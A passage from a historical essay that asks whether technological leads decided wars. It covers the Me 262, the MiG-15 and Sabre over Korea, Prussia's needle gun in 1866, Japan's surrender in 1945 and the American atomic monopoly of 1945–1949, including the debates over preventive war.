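Price's figure of three weeks applies only to one small unit, so it probably understates the delay. The first full jet fighter wing began to form in November, and it might have started a month or two earlier if it had received the autumn's aircraft. But the engine was not ready for mass production until June, so no order in May could have held back a large fighter force that summer. Göring may have done more harm in February 1940, when he cut the jet engine programme to 35 engineers because he expected to win the war with the aircraft he had. More engineers might have produced a usable engine sooner, but Germany would still have been short of nickel.

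Hitler's idea also made some sense. He wanted fast bombers to attack Allied troops as they came ashore in France, where piston bombers would have had little chance of getting through. Price thinks that about fifty jets might have caused the American landing at Omaha Beach to fail. That seems doubtful, because the bomber version's largest effort, 55 sorties against British troops on 14 February 1945, dropped about 27 tonnes of bombs and did little damage. A crowded beach would have been an easier target, but no Me 262 unit was ready for combat on the day of the landings.

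In aircraft quality, the German lead lasted from July 1944 until Germany surrendered in May 1945, but it lasted less than three months if it is counted as ending with the Allied countermeasure. It did not decide any battle or campaign.

### The engine that Britain sold

After the war Britain had some of the best jet engines in the world. The Rolls-Royce Nene, which first ran in October 1944, gave about 5,000 pounds of thrust, well over twice as much as the German Jumo 004. The Soviet Union was copying German engines, which were weak and wore out quickly. In 1946 the new Labour government, which wanted better relations with Moscow, allowed Rolls-Royce to sell the Soviet Union Nenes and a smaller engine, the Derwent. Rolls-Royce delivered a few dozen engines in 1946 and 1947.

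Soviet engineers measured and copied both engines without a licence. They finished the drawings fairly quickly but had more trouble with Nimonic 80, the British nickel-chromium alloy that kept the turbine blades from creeping. The first Soviet substitute, used in the Derwent copy, withstood the heat but still stretched, the problem Germany had faced. Buying the engines gave them a proven design and a sample of the metal, but they still had to learn to make it themselves.

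The MiG-15 fighter first flew on 30 December 1947 and entered service in 1949, powered by a Soviet copy of the Nene. Soviet designers were also working on their own engines, so the sale probably saved them a year or more. That time mattered, because a two-year delay would have kept the MiG-15 from its first squadrons until 1951, after the Korean War had begun.

### The MiG-15 and the Sabre over Korea

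MiG-15s with Soviet pilots entered the Korean War on 1 November 1950, flying from bases in China. They were faster than any American jet then in Korea. Their wings were swept back, which delays the sharp rise in drag near the speed of sound, while the American jets had straight wings. The MiG's engine was derived from the British Nene, and the US Navy's Panther fighter used a version of the same engine built under licence in America. On 9 November a Panther pilot shot down a MiG-15.

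The United States already had a comparable fighter, the swept-wing F-86 Sabre. It had first flown in October 1947, nearly three months before the MiG-15, and was in service at home. The Air Force shipped a wing of Sabres across the Pacific, and one of its pilots shot down a MiG on 17 December. The Soviet lead over Korea had lasted about six and a half weeks, roughly the time it took to move the aircraft.

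The MiG and the Sabre were close in performance. The MiG climbed faster, flew higher and had more destructive cannon, while the Sabre dived better and was easier to control at high speed. At the end of the war the US Air Force credited its Sabre pilots with 792 MiGs for 78 Sabres lost in air combat, a ratio of ten to one. Later researchers compared these claims with Soviet and Chinese records and found a much lower ratio. In 2008 analysts at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, estimated it at about 1.8 to 1 overall and 1.3 to 1 against MiGs flown by Soviet pilots.

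Both estimates depend on incomplete records, but they involve the same aircraft. Many of the Soviet pilots, like many of the Americans, had fought in the Second World War, and combat between them was nearly even. The Sabres did much better against Chinese and North Korean pilots, most of whom had far less experience. Training therefore explains more of the American success than the aircraft does.

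The MiG changed how the Americans bombed. On 23 October 1951 MiGs shot down three B-29 heavy bombers from a force of eight or nine attacking an airfield at Namsi, and badly damaged most of the others. Within days the Air Force stopped sending B-29s over north-western Korea in daylight. They went back at night, when the MiG pilots, whose aircraft carried no radar, could seldom find them. By then the front line had hardly moved for months, and it stayed near the same place until the armistice of July 1953.

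## Prussia in 1866 and Japan in 1945: wars that ended before the weapon was matched

Austria in 1866 and Japan in 1945 had no equal to the enemy's new weapon and no time to make one. The United States, by contrast, could answer the MiG-15 within weeks because it already had an equal fighter to ship to Korea. Prussia beat Austria in about six weeks with infantry whose rifles loaded from the rear of the barrel. Japan surrendered eight days after the first atomic bomb. These two wars are the strongest candidates for a technological lead that decided a war, but both winners also had other large advantages.

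### The needle gun

Austrian infantry carried the Lorenz rifle, a muzzle-loader. A soldier had to push powder and bullet down the barrel from the front, which took 10 to 15 separate movements according to *The development of infantry rifles and basic military tactic* (Németh, 2018). Prussian infantry carried a rifle by the gunmaker Johann Nikolaus Dreyse. The soldier opened a bolt at the back of the barrel and pushed in a paper cartridge that held bullet, powder and primer together. The trigger drove a long needle through the paper and powder to strike the primer, so the rifle was called the needle gun.

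EBSCO, a reference publisher, gives the needle gun a rate of five to six rounds a minute. Wikipedia's *Dreyse needle gun* claims that a Prussian could fire five shots in the time an Austrian took to reload, which would mean the Austrian fired only about one shot a minute. A trained man with a muzzle-loading rifle could usually fire two or three, so the Prussian advantage was probably two or three to one.

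Prussian soldiers could reload lying down, while Austrians had to stand or kneel in full view of the enemy. The Austrian Lorenz rifle had the longer range, but *From the Lorenz Gun of Königgrätz to the Ordnance Weapon M1895* points out that this mattered little against men who stayed behind cover. Németh, who test-fired weapons of the period, found the Prussian needle gun no more accurate than the Lorenz. He attributes the heavy losses of 1866 to rapid fire from within about 225 metres.

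### A weapon that Austria could have had

Prussia adopted the needle gun in 1841, 25 years before the war of 1866. It tried to keep the rifle secret, calling it a "light percussion rifle" and storing the finished weapons until it had enough to issue. Finze (2021), in *Prussian Needle Guns*, reports that about 45,000 were in store by early 1848. In June that year revolutionaries stormed the Berlin arsenal and took some of them, and the army recovered all but 30. Prussian troops used the rifle in combat the following year, and every large European army soon had examples to test.

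None of them adopted the needle gun. It had faults, including a breech that leaked hot gas, and many officers thought its cartridges too dangerous. The new muzzle-loading rifles shot further and did a little better on the practice range. Németh blames Austria's refusal on a conservative officer corps and a shortage of money. Austria had also lost a war in 1859 to France, whose infantry attacked with the bayonet, and the Austrian army copied the French method. From 1860 Prussia even offered needle guns to the smaller German states at 15 thalers each, in return for agreements that tied their armies to Prussia's.

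The Austrians had one more warning in 1864, when they fought beside Prussia against Denmark. At Lundby, on 3 July, a Danish company in close formation charged a Prussian one and lost about half its men, while three Prussians were wounded.

Finze puts Prussia's technical lead with the needle gun at nearly 20 years. It lasted about 18 if counted from the gun's first combat use in 1849 to 1867, when Austria and France were re-equipping. The lead lasted far longer than the 1866 war because Prussia's rivals did not want the weapon.

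### What else beat Austria

The decisive battle took place on 3 July 1866 near Königgrätz in Bohemia, now in the Czech Republic. The losses there and in three other battles give some idea of the rifle's effect.

| Battle | Infantry rifles | Losses, Prussia and allies | Losses, opponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lundby, 1864 | Needle gun against Danish muzzle-loader | 3 | About 100 |
| Trautenau, June 1866 | Needle gun against Austrian muzzle-loader | About 1,300 | About 4,800 |
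| Königgrätz, July 1866 | Needle gun against Austrian muzzle-loader | About 9,000 | About 44,000, half of them prisoners |
| Gravelotte, 1870 | Needle gun against French breech-loader | About 20,000 | About 12,000 |

Trautenau is the clearest case, because Austria won it and still lost nearly four men for every Prussian lost. But the losses in the table also depend on who was attacking. The Danes and Austrians often charged, whereas at Gravelotte the Germans advanced on French troops who had dug in.

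Austrian doctrine called for battalion-sized columns to cross open ground quickly and finish with the bayonet. *International analysis of battlefield performance in the Austro-Prussian War, 1866–1870* (Bennett, 2022) describes these tactics as matching Austria's weaknesses almost exactly to Prussia's strengths. Prussian infantry moved in companies, about a quarter the size, and spread out before contact. Austria's German allies provide a rough comparison because they fought the same enemy with different tactics. Bennett finds that Bavaria and Hanover, which fought more defensively in lines, generally suffered less humiliating defeats than the contingents that charged. Hanover's one victory, at Langensalza, is weaker evidence for these defensive tactics because many of the Prussians there were reservists who still had muzzle-loaders.

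Austria also had to fight Italy, Prussia's ally. On 24 June, at Custoza, Austrian infantry using the Lorenz rifle and the bayonet beat an Italian army that also had muzzle-loaders. The same weapon and tactics failed in Bohemia, where the Prussians had breech-loaders.

Prussia's chief of staff, Helmuth von Moltke, brought his armies to the frontier on five railway lines and then directed them by telegraph. Austria had one railway line to the same area. According to HistoryNet's review of Geoffrey Wawro's history of the war, Wawro thinks Moltke's skill would have gone unrewarded without the "awful ineptitude" of the Austrian staff. The Austrian commander, Ludwig von Benedek, received his post late and deployed slowly. Németh also faults him for missing the chance to attack the Prussian armies separately before they joined.

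Prussia's lead did not extend to artillery. Austria's rifled field guns were more mobile than the Prussian breech-loaders and quicker to reload than observers had expected, according to Ultima Project's *The Austrian M.1863 rifled muzzle-loading field gun (4-pdr)* (2018). Much of Prussia's artillery was still smoothbore, with a shorter range. On the morning of Königgrätz, the Austrian guns inflicted heavy losses on the Prussian First Army.

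The infantry fighting, however, favoured Prussia. Austrian commanders sent battalion after battalion into a wood called the Swiepwald against a single Prussian division, exposing their right flank. In the afternoon Prussia's Second Army arrived on that flank, and the Prussian Guards took the village of Chlum, behind the Austrian centre. According to museum-digital, a museum database, two Prussian divisions destroyed 38 of the 49 battalions in four Austrian corps. Rapid fire let the division in the Swiepwald hold on, but Moltke's plan had brought the Second Army to Chlum.

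The needle gun seems to have won Prussia the individual fights, and Prussian planning turned those wins into victory in the war. With muzzle-loaders, Prussia would still have had its railways and general staff, and might well have won, but more slowly. Speed mattered because the French emperor, Napoleon III, hoped to gain territory by brokering a settlement, and the Prussian victory at Königgrätz ended that hope before he could act on it.

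### Imitation, and a peace that lasted

Austria and Prussia agreed preliminary peace terms on 26 July. That summer an Austrian commission chose a design by the Viennese gunsmith Karl Wänzl for converting the Lorenz into a breech-loader, and in 1867 it selected a new rifle, the Werndl. Németh calls this unusually fast and ranks the Werndl among the most modern rifles in Europe, but Dredger, in *1866–1876*, blames poor spending decisions and internal rivalry for slowing the reforms. Newland explains in *A Forgotten Giant* that Austrian gunmakers had also not fully moved to interchangeable parts. Austria could not have re-equipped its army in six weeks, even if it had ordered breech-loaders on the first day of the war.

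France moved just as quickly and adopted a better rifle, the Chassepot, in August 1866. It also used a needle but had a rubber ring to seal the breech. Weapons and Warfare gives it three times the needle gun's range, although other estimates are closer to double. When France and Prussia went to war in July 1870, Prussia's advantage in rifles had become a disadvantage. At Gravelotte in August, the Prussian Guard lost about 8,000 men attacking the village of St Privat across open slopes.

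Prussia also won the Franco-Prussian War. Its army had studied its artillery's failures in 1866, and by 1870 its steel breech-loading guns opened fire early and concentrated on the same targets. The French had bought better rifles and dug trenches but overlooked the guns, and Bennett writes that for France "learning half a lesson was almost as bad as learning nothing."

The settlement of 1866 outlasted the technological lead that had helped to produce it. Austria gave Venetia to Italy and accepted the end of the German Confederation, which it had led since 1815. Prussia annexed Hanover, Electoral Hesse, Nassau, Frankfurt and Schleswig-Holstein, and formed the remaining northern states into a confederation under its control. It took no territory from Austria itself, which made revenge less attractive, and Austria stayed neutral when Prussia and France went to war in 1870. The southern states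 joined the new German Empire in 1871, and Austria never regained its leading position in Germany.

The 1866 war was decisive for the balance of power in Europe, and the needle gun was one of the main causes of its outcome. Major Prien, who recommended the rifle to the Prussian crown prince in 1838, predicted that 60,000 men armed with it and led by a talented general could determine Prussia's borders.

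### Japan's last nine days

By the summer of 1945 Japan was close to defeat. It had lost most of its navy, its armies were scattered across what remained of its empire, and American bombers had burned most of its large cities. On 26 July the Allies issued the Potsdam Declaration, which demanded unconditional surrender. The six men of Japan's Supreme War Council hoped instead that the Soviet Union, still neutral towards Japan, would help them negotiate better terms. The army massed troops on the southern island of Kyushu, where it correctly expected the Americans to land. The Americans had set the landing for 1 November.

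| Date (Japanese time) | Event |
|---|---|
| 6 August | An American bomber drops a uranium bomb on Hiroshima |
| 8 August | Emperor Hirohito tells his foreign minister that the war must end. Late that evening the Soviet Union declares war |
| 9 August | Soviet troops invade Manchuria just after midnight. The council meets in the morning and splits three to three over terms. A plutonium bomb hits Nagasaki at 11:02 |
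| 10 August | In the early hours Hirohito sides with those ready to accept Potsdam if the throne survives, and Japan makes that offer |
| 12 August | Tokyo receives the American reply, which places the emperor under the authority of the Allied commander |
| 14 August | Hirohito intervenes again and Japan accepts. That night army officers occupy the palace grounds, but their coup fails by morning |
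| 15 August | Japanese radio broadcasts the emperor's announcement at noon |

The Moscow Times' *Historians Rethink Soviet Role in Japan Defeat* gives the death tolls as 140,000 in Hiroshima and 80,000 in Nagasaki.

The United States had used both bombs it had ready. On 10 August General Leslie Groves, who ran the bomb project, reported that the next would be ready to drop after 17 or 18 August. President Truman then forbade its use without his express authority. On 13 August staff officers in Washington expected about three bombs a month, or perhaps seven more by the end of October.

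Japan's leaders did not know how many atomic bombs the United States had. Admiral Toyoda Soemu, the navy's chief of staff, doubted that the Americans had enough material for many. On 9 August the army minister, Anami Korechika, told his colleagues that there might be a hundred more. A captured American pilot who knew nothing about the project had made up that number under interrogation. The threat of further bombs may have influenced them more than the real supply justified.

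### The bomb or the Soviet invasion

For about two decades after the war, most Americans accepted that the bombs had ended it, according to the Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Ending the Pacific War* (2009). The Japanese historian Sadao Asada and the American historian Richard Frank still give the bombs the main role in ending the war. Asada relies largely on the events of 8 August, when Hirohito told the foreign minister, Tōgō Shigenori, that Japan could not continue the war against such a weapon. The Soviet Union had not yet attacked. The prime minister, Suzuki Kantarō, tried to call the council that day, but a member was unavailable and the meeting had to wait until the next morning.

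Asada also argues that the bomb let the army surrender without admitting that it had fought badly, since it could say that science had beaten it. The navy minister, Yonai Mitsumasa, privately called both the bombs and the Soviet attack gifts from heaven, so his remark is not evidence that one mattered more than the other.

Frank, in *Downfall* (1999), relies on Japanese messages decoded by American codebreakers. In July Japan's ambassador in Moscow urged his government to accept unconditional surrender with only the throne protected, and Tōgō refused. Other decrypts showed large reinforcements arriving in Kyushu. Frank concludes that before Hiroshima Japan's rulers were preparing for a last battle, and that nothing short of the bomb would have made the emperor step in when he did.

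Tsuyoshi Hasegawa, the best-known advocate of the view that the Soviet invasion did more than the bomb to bring about Japan's surrender, answers Asada and Frank directly in *The Atomic Bombs and the Soviet Invasion* (2007). He points out that Tokyo kept seeking Soviet mediation after Hiroshima and on 7 August sent its ambassador an urgent request for Moscow's answer. The council met and began to discuss surrender terms only after the Soviet invasion. According to the Nuclear Museum's summary of his argument, Japan's leaders had grown used to the destruction of cities and saw the atomic bomb as a larger version of it. The firebombing of Tokyo had killed about 100,000 people in a single night in March.

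Japan's strategy may be the best evidence for Hasegawa's side. In *The Winning Weapon?* (2007), Ward Wilson describes two Japanese plans for getting better terms, which were to seek Soviet mediation and to inflict heavy losses on an American landing on Kyushu. He argues that both could still have worked after Hiroshima, but that neither could after the Soviet invasion. This is plainly true of mediation, but less convincing for the battle on Kyushu, because the Soviet Union had few landing craft and could not have reached the island that autumn. The northern island of Hokkaido was much more exposed, and on 13 August Suzuki warned that the Soviets would take it if Japan delayed surrender.

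The emperor's statements are little help in judging how much the bomb and the Soviet entry into the war each contributed to Japan's surrender. His broadcast of 15 August mentioned the "new and most cruel bomb" but not the Soviet entry. Two days later, his message to the armed forces cited the Soviet entry but not the bomb. Each seems to have been written to persuade its audience, and the soldiers he most needed to persuade were overseas, many of them facing the Soviet army.

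*Soviet checkmate finished Japan* (The Japan Times, 2005) reports Hasegawa's belief that Japan would have fought on after the bombs if the Soviets had stayed out, and would have surrendered soon after a Soviet attack even without the bombs. Nobody can test either claim, because Hiroshima and the Soviet attack came less than three days apart. Hasegawa also argues that Stalin brought the invasion forward by two days after Hiroshima, in a race to enter the war before Japan gave up. In an exchange with Hasegawa, Asada objected that any such race lasted only two weeks. If Hasegawa is right about the date, part of the Soviet shock on 9 August was an effect of the bomb.

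Three of the six council members still held out for further conditions after Hiroshima and the Soviet invasion, and news of Nagasaki did not move them. This suggests that neither shock was enough to convince the army, and that surrender depended on the emperor's willingness to overrule it. Hirohito was already moving towards peace on 8 August, which supports Asada's argument, but his ministers had held back in the hope of mediation until the invasion ended that hope. The most defensible view is that the bomb and the invasion together ended the war in August, and that the evidence does not show which could have done so alone.

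### A war that was already lost

Hasegawa, quoted in Stars and Stripes, said that "True defeat and surrender are two different things." Japan had been losing for at least a year, and no available weapon could have changed that, but it was unclear how long it would keep fighting. In 1946 the United States Strategic Bombing Survey, an official study, concluded that Japan would certainly have surrendered by the end of 1945, and probably by 1 November, without the atomic bombs, the Soviet attack or an invasion. Frank and other later historians have shown that many of the Japanese officials interviewed for the survey had said otherwise. Blockade and hunger might have forced a surrender by winter, but many people would have died before then, especially in the parts of Asia that Japan still occupied.

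The atomic bomb probably shortened the war by weeks or months, but it did not decide who won. Japan had no prospect of matching it, since Japanese atomic research never got beyond the laboratory. The bomb may have had more influence on the postwar settlement. On 16 August Stalin asked to occupy the northern half of Hokkaido, and Truman refused. A war that lasted into the autumn would have given Soviet forces time to take all of Korea and perhaps part of Japan.

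The United States ran the occupation of Japan's main islands. In 1947 Japan adopted a constitution drafted by American officials, and in 1951 it signed a security treaty with the United States, two years after the Soviet Union had tested its own bomb. Like the peace of 1866, this settlement outlasted the victor's lead in weapons. By then it depended on American troops in Japan and on both governments' fear of the Soviet Union.

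## The American atomic monopoly, 1945–1949: what it did and did not achieve

Only the United States had atomic bombs from the surrender of Japan until August 1949, a period that Bostrom compares to a decisive strategic advantage. Yet during those years the Soviet Union tightened its hold on Eastern Europe, blockaded Berlin and built its own bomb. For most of this period the United States had few bombs and few crews able to use them, and its president hoped never to use them again.

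### A bomb that crews could not keep ready

The American stockpile consisted of unassembled bomb parts. The standard bomb was Fat Man, the type that had destroyed Nagasaki. Sixty-four blocks of high explosive squeezed a ball of plutonium until a chain reaction began. According to the historian James Abrahamson, the bomb could not be stored fully assembled. The plutonium gave off enough heat to soften the explosive within hours. The batteries took a day to charge, and after three days the crew had to remove the bomb's casing to recharge them. The polonium that helped start the reaction lost half its strength about every four months.

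The scientists who had assembled the wartime bombs were going home. In August 1946 Norris Bradbury, the director of Los Alamos, warned that factories could make the parts of a bomb sooner than the government could gather and train a crew to assemble them. That month the army formed a battalion at Sandia Base in New Mexico, and the battalion assembled its first bomb by the end of the year. In a war exercise in November 1947, its men flew the parts of six bombs and a portable building to an airfield in Utah, finished the bombs there and handed them to a bomber group. The group dropped one, without its plutonium, over a test range in California, and the explosive went off at the right height.

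Only 22 bombers could carry the bomb in 1947, according to *Atomic Cowboys* (Battle, 2026). They were B-29s with a radius of about 2,000 miles, so they could not reach the Soviet Union from the United States and return. They needed bases in Europe or Asia, and for some targets the planners privately accepted that crews would fly one way. The Atomic Energy Commission, a civilian agency, held the bombs, rather than Strategic Air Command, the bomber force that would have fought the war.

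General Curtis LeMay took over Strategic Air Command in October 1948. In January 1949 he ordered his crews to make a simulated night attack on Dayton, Ohio, from high altitude and by radar. Although nobody was defending the city, no crew completed the mission as planned, and many would have missed by a mile or two.

### How many bombs a war would need

The first estimate of how many atomic bombs the United States would need came within weeks of Japan's surrender. In September 1945 the Army Air Forces listed 66 Soviet cities of strategic importance and picked 15 as the first targets. The planners thought ten of the 15 would need three bombs each, four would need two and one would need a single bomb, for a total of 39 (War Department, 1945). They added ten bombs for enemy bases in the Western Hemisphere and ten for targets such as the Suez Canal, which brought the total to 59.

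They then expected to lose 35 per cent of the bombers and thought that about 75 per cent of the bombs dropped would land close enough. That meant about 48 per cent of the bombs would succeed (0.65 × 0.75), so they needed 59 ÷ 0.48, or 123 bombs. Destroying all 66 cities would take 466.

General Groves called these numbers excessive. He thought a bomb could make a city useless without flattening it, as Hiroshima showed. If one bomb was enough for each city, the 15 cities would need about 31 bombs instead of 81, not counting the other targets.

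The Department of Energy's *Declassification of Certain Characteristics of the United States Nuclear Weapon Stockpile* (1993) lists how many bombs the country actually had. The last two columns below apply the planners' 48 per cent to that stock.

| Year | Bombs in stock | Expected to hit their targets | How many of the 15 priority cities they could destroy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1945 | 2 | 1 | None for certain |
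| 1946 | 9 | 4 | 1 |
| 1947 | 13 | 6 | 2 |
| 1948 | 50 | 24 | 9 |
| 1949 | 170 | 82 | All 15, with about 40 bombs to spare |

The stock passed the minimum of 123 bombs only in 1949, the year the monopoly ended, and passed 466 in 1952. On Groves's assumption the shortfall was less serious, because the 24 bombs expected to succeed out of the 50 in the 1948 stock could have hit every priority city. But 24 would have succeeded only if there were enough crews, aircraft and forward bases to deliver all 50.

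NRDC's *Table of US Nuclear Warheads, 1945-2002*, compiled by an American environmental group, gives higher numbers than the official figures, including 32 bombs in 1947 and 110 in 1948. The official figures are probably better because they rest on the government's own records. The usable stock may have been even smaller than those figures suggest. In April 1947, when the Atomic Energy Commission first reported to President Truman, the country probably had parts for seven complete bombs, none of them assembled. Abrahamson quotes a witness who thought that Truman "looked grim and gray" when he learned this.

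Few people knew how many atomic bombs the United States had. Senator Brien McMahon, who wrote the law that created the Atomic Energy Commission, complained in a 1949 speech (reproduced in the Federation of American Scientists' *U.S. Nuclear Stockpile Secrecy*, 2010) that the public could not tell whether the country had five bombs or five hundred. War planners knew little more. Those who drew up the Broiler plan in 1947 assumed that at least 100 bombs would be available, about twice the stock of June 1948.

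| War plan | Bombs it would use | Bombs in stock that year |
|---|---|---|
| Broiler, 1947 | 34 on 24 cities | 13 |
| Halfmoon, 1948 | 50 on 20 cities | 50 |
| Trojan, 1949 | 133 on 70 cities | 170 |

The American stock of atomic bombs grew quickly after 1947 for two reasons. Tests in the Pacific in the spring of 1948 proved new designs that used scarce fissile material more efficiently, and one of them released nearly twice the energy of the first bomb of 1945. Factories also began making the first mass-produced bomb in March 1949, according to Norris, Cochran and Arkin. The air force decided at the end of 1947 to build a strong atomic striking force, but tight budgets held it back until the Korean War, as Moody (1995) shows in *Building a Strategic Air Force*.

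Truman deliberately kept defence budgets tight. In 1948 the armed services asked for $29 billion for the following budget year and said that $23.6 billion would only maintain their existing forces. Truman asked Congress for $14.24 billion. He wanted to avoid provoking the Soviet Union by appearing to rearm, and the money saved helped pay for Europe's recovery. James Forrestal, the secretary of defence, called this a calculated risk and counted on the atomic monopoly to help offset it.

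### What the bombs would have done

In May 1949 a committee of officers gave the Joint Chiefs of Staff the first systematic estimate of what an atomic attack would achieve. Their report, *Evaluation of Effect on Soviet War Effort* (Harmon, Rice and colleagues), assumed that every bomb in the Trojan war plan would reach its target and that half would land within 3,000 feet of the aiming point. Under these assumptions, the attack would kill up to 2.7 million people, injure another four million and cut Soviet industrial capacity by 30 to 40 per cent.

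The committee thought that the bombing would not by itself make the Soviet Union surrender, and would make most Soviet people more willing to fight. Soviet armies could still advance quickly into Western Europe, the Middle East and the Far East, though they would later run short of fuel. The Joint Chiefs agreed in general but called the psychological conclusions informed opinion. They also noted that some industries, such as oil, would lose much more of their capacity than others.

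These estimates assume that every bomb is delivered. In the committee's tables, the deaths and the damaged area fall by half if only half the bombs arrive, which is close to the 48 per cent that planners had assumed in 1945. The loss of industry would then be nearer 15 to 20 per cent. In 1941 the Soviet Union fought on after the German invasion took territory that produced more than half of its coal and steel, so it seems unlikely that the bombs of 1949 would have forced a quick surrender. The committee still thought the advantages of using them early would be "transcending", because nothing else could do such damage so fast.

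### Concessions in 1945 and 1946

American leaders at first hoped that the bomb would make the Soviet Union easier to deal with. In September 1945 James Byrnes, the secretary of state, went to London to negotiate the peace treaties. He reportedly told the Soviet foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, that if Molotov kept stalling, Byrnes would pull an atomic bomb out of his hip pocket. The remark was at least half a joke. The conference ended without agreement, and Byrnes concluded that the Russians would not be intimidated. In December he took a friendlier approach in Moscow, but won only token changes to the governments of Romania and Bulgaria.

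Atomic pressure is more plausible in two cases from 1946. The first was in northern Iran, where Soviet troops stayed past the agreed date in March and left in May. Truman later claimed to have sent Stalin an ultimatum, but historians have found no record of one. Iran had complained to the United Nations and promised Stalin an oil concession, which its parliament refused to approve once the troops had gone. The complaint and the promise are enough to explain the withdrawal.

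In August 1946 the Soviet Union demanded a share in defending the Turkish Straits. Truman decided to resist, by force if necessary, and sent an aircraft carrier. By October Moscow had stopped pressing. The historian Eduard Mark argues that Stalin gave way because a Soviet spy in the British embassy in Washington had reported that the Americans were serious. This is the strongest example of a Soviet retreat during the monopoly, but the evidence concerns a threat of general war, and nobody has shown that the nine atomic bombs the United States then had made the difference.

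### Control of atomic energy on American terms

In June 1946 the financier Bernard Baruch presented an American plan at the United Nations. An international authority would own or control dangerous atomic work everywhere and inspect every country. No state could use its veto to escape punishment for breaking the rules. The United States would give up its bombs, but only after the controls were working.

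The Soviet Union proposed the reverse order, banning and destroying the bombs first and agreeing on controls later. From Moscow's point of view, the American plan would have opened the Soviet Union to inspectors and stopped its own project while the United States still had bombs. In December the UN's atomic commission approved the plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the plan went no further.

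The monopoly let the United States write the plan but not force anyone to accept it. It also gave Stalin a strong reason to refuse, because accepting would have left him permanently without the weapon. The monopoly helped bring about its own end by pushing him to build a bomb. He had already told his scientists that "The equilibrium has been destroyed" and that they must give him a bomb as quickly as possible.

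### The Berlin blockade

On 24 June 1948, in the third year of the American monopoly, the Soviet Union cut the roads, railways and canals to the western sectors of Berlin, which lay deep inside the Soviet zone of Germany. The western powers responded by flying in food and coal.

In July the United States also sent about 60 B-29s to Britain. The press took them for atomic bombers, but the only aircraft modified to carry the bomb, about 30 of them, were in New Mexico. On 21 July Forrestal asked Truman to give the military possession of the bombs. Wellerstein (2025) quotes Truman's reply that the bomb "isn't a military weapon", because it killed women, children and unarmed people. Truman refused the request two days later.

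Truman was more ambiguous in September 1948, when he accepted NSC-30, a policy paper that reserved to the president the decision to use the bomb. The paper also advised against raising any public doubt about American willingness to use it, since doubt might encourage the aggression that the United States wanted to prevent. Days later he told military leaders that he prayed he would never have to order its use, but that he would do so if necessary. They also discussed building storage for bombs in Britain, which would save ten days in an emergency. The bombs were still in the United States during the Berlin blockade, the most dangerous crisis of the monopoly.

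Stalin ended the blockade on 12 May 1949 without getting what he wanted. The western zones became the Federal Republic of Germany later that month. He gave up because the airlift had got the city through the winter, which he had probably not expected, and because a western ban on trade was hurting the Soviet zone.

The bomb may explain why Soviet forces harassed transport aircraft during the Berlin airlift but did not try to shoot them down, although they could easily have done so. Stalin had good reason to avoid war with the United States in any case, since the Soviet Union had lost about 27 million people in the Second World War. But if he expected atomic attack in a general war, he had one more reason to keep the crisis from becoming one. The evidence suggests that the monopoly limited how far he took the blockade but did not stop him from starting it.

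### Deterring an attack on Western Europe

The Soviet army could probably have overrun most of Western Europe. According to Battle, there were 175 Soviet divisions and 75 Eastern European ones against fewer than 20 on the western side, though many of the Soviet divisions were far below full strength. The American army had shrunk from over eight million men to fewer than two million in nine months, according to American Foreign Relations' *Nuclear Strategy and Diplomacy*. The Soviets did not attack, and many people at the time credited the bomb.

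The American monopoly may have deterred a Soviet invasion of Western Europe, but only if Stalin wanted to attack, and American officials mostly doubted that he did. In April 1947 General Dwight Eisenhower, speaking for the Joint Chiefs, predicted that the Soviet Union would not start a war within five years except by "stupidity or blunder". The National Security Council also judged, in a November 1948 paper, that war would most likely result from a miscalculation. Historians working in the Soviet archives since 1991 have not found a plan from these years for an unprovoked invasion of Western Europe.

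The bomb probably did more for the confidence of the western governments. It let the United States promise to defend Europe, formally in the North Atlantic Treaty of April 1949, without paying for an army large enough to do it. This benefit was real but rested partly on a bluff. A month after the treaty, the Harmon committee concluded that the bombs would not stop a Soviet advance.

### The case for preventive war

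Some people thought the United States should use the monopoly before it ran out. General Groves wrote in January 1946 that a ruthlessly realistic country would not let any state outside its firm alliances build atomic weapons, and would destroy such a state's ability to build them before it became a threat. The mathematician John von Neumann, who had helped design the Nagasaki bomb, thought war was certain once both sides were armed. *Life* magazine's 1957 obituary attributes to him the remark "With the Russians it is not a question of whether but of when."

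He argued that if war was certain, it was better to fight it while only one side had atomic bombs, because a later war would kill many more people. He also argued that if the monopoly was temporary, each month of waiting would make the war worse. This second claim is hard to dispute, so his argument depends on whether war was certain. The Cold War ended without a nuclear war, which is evidence against his view, although one good outcome does not show that the risk was small.

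The British philosopher Bertrand Russell made a related case, and scholars still dispute what he meant. In 1946 he proposed that the western powers should press the Soviet Union to join an international authority over atomic weapons, with war to follow if it refused. In November 1948 newspapers reported that he had told an audience at Westminster School that the West should fight Russia before it had the bomb. He protested that he had only urged threatening war. In the 1950s he denied ever having supported preventive war, but in a 1959 BBC interview he accepted that he had favoured threatening it.

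The philosopher Ray Perkins defends Russell by distinguishing a conditional threat from a proposal to attack. The distinction is fair, since Russell expected Stalin to give in. But Russell admitted in the same interview that one cannot make such a threat without being ready to carry it out. So his view committed him to war if Stalin refused, and Stalin had just rejected the Baruch plan.

Truman's government rejected preventive war, most fully in the strategy paper NSC-68 of April 1950. The paper argued that a surprise attack would probably not make the Soviet Union surrender, that Soviet forces could still occupy much of Europe and Asia, and that many Americans would find such a war morally repugnant. In August the navy secretary, Francis Matthews, publicly suggested starting a war to compel peace. The White House disowned the speech, and on 1 September Truman said on the radio that preventive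 war was a weapon of dictators.

The government also lacked the information needed for such a war. In a talk at the Carnegie Council, the historian Michael Gordin said that the West had no human spies in the Soviet Union during the monopoly. Target folders relied on old photographs and interviews with former prisoners of war. The Americans did not know where the Soviet atomic plants were, and forecasts of the first Soviet bomb varied so widely that nobody could say how long the United States could safely wait.

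### Did the United States fail to press a decisive advantage?

One counterargument is that this weakness was self-inflicted, because the United States stopped trying to make many bombs and sent its crews home. Had it decided in 1945 to keep its monopoly by force, it would have kept its wartime air force, overseas bases and bomb production. It would then have needed only to hit enough Soviet cities to make the government give way, as two bombs had helped to do in Japan.

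In August 1945, Washington expected to produce three atomic bombs a month. At that rate, the United States would have made 120 bombs between September 1945 and December 1948. It actually had 50 in stock in 1948, and air planners wanted at least 123. The estimate of 120 may be too high, because the Hanford reactors that made the plutonium were deteriorating and engineers feared they would have to shut some down. But it shows that a determined government could have had a serious force perhaps a year before the Soviet test.

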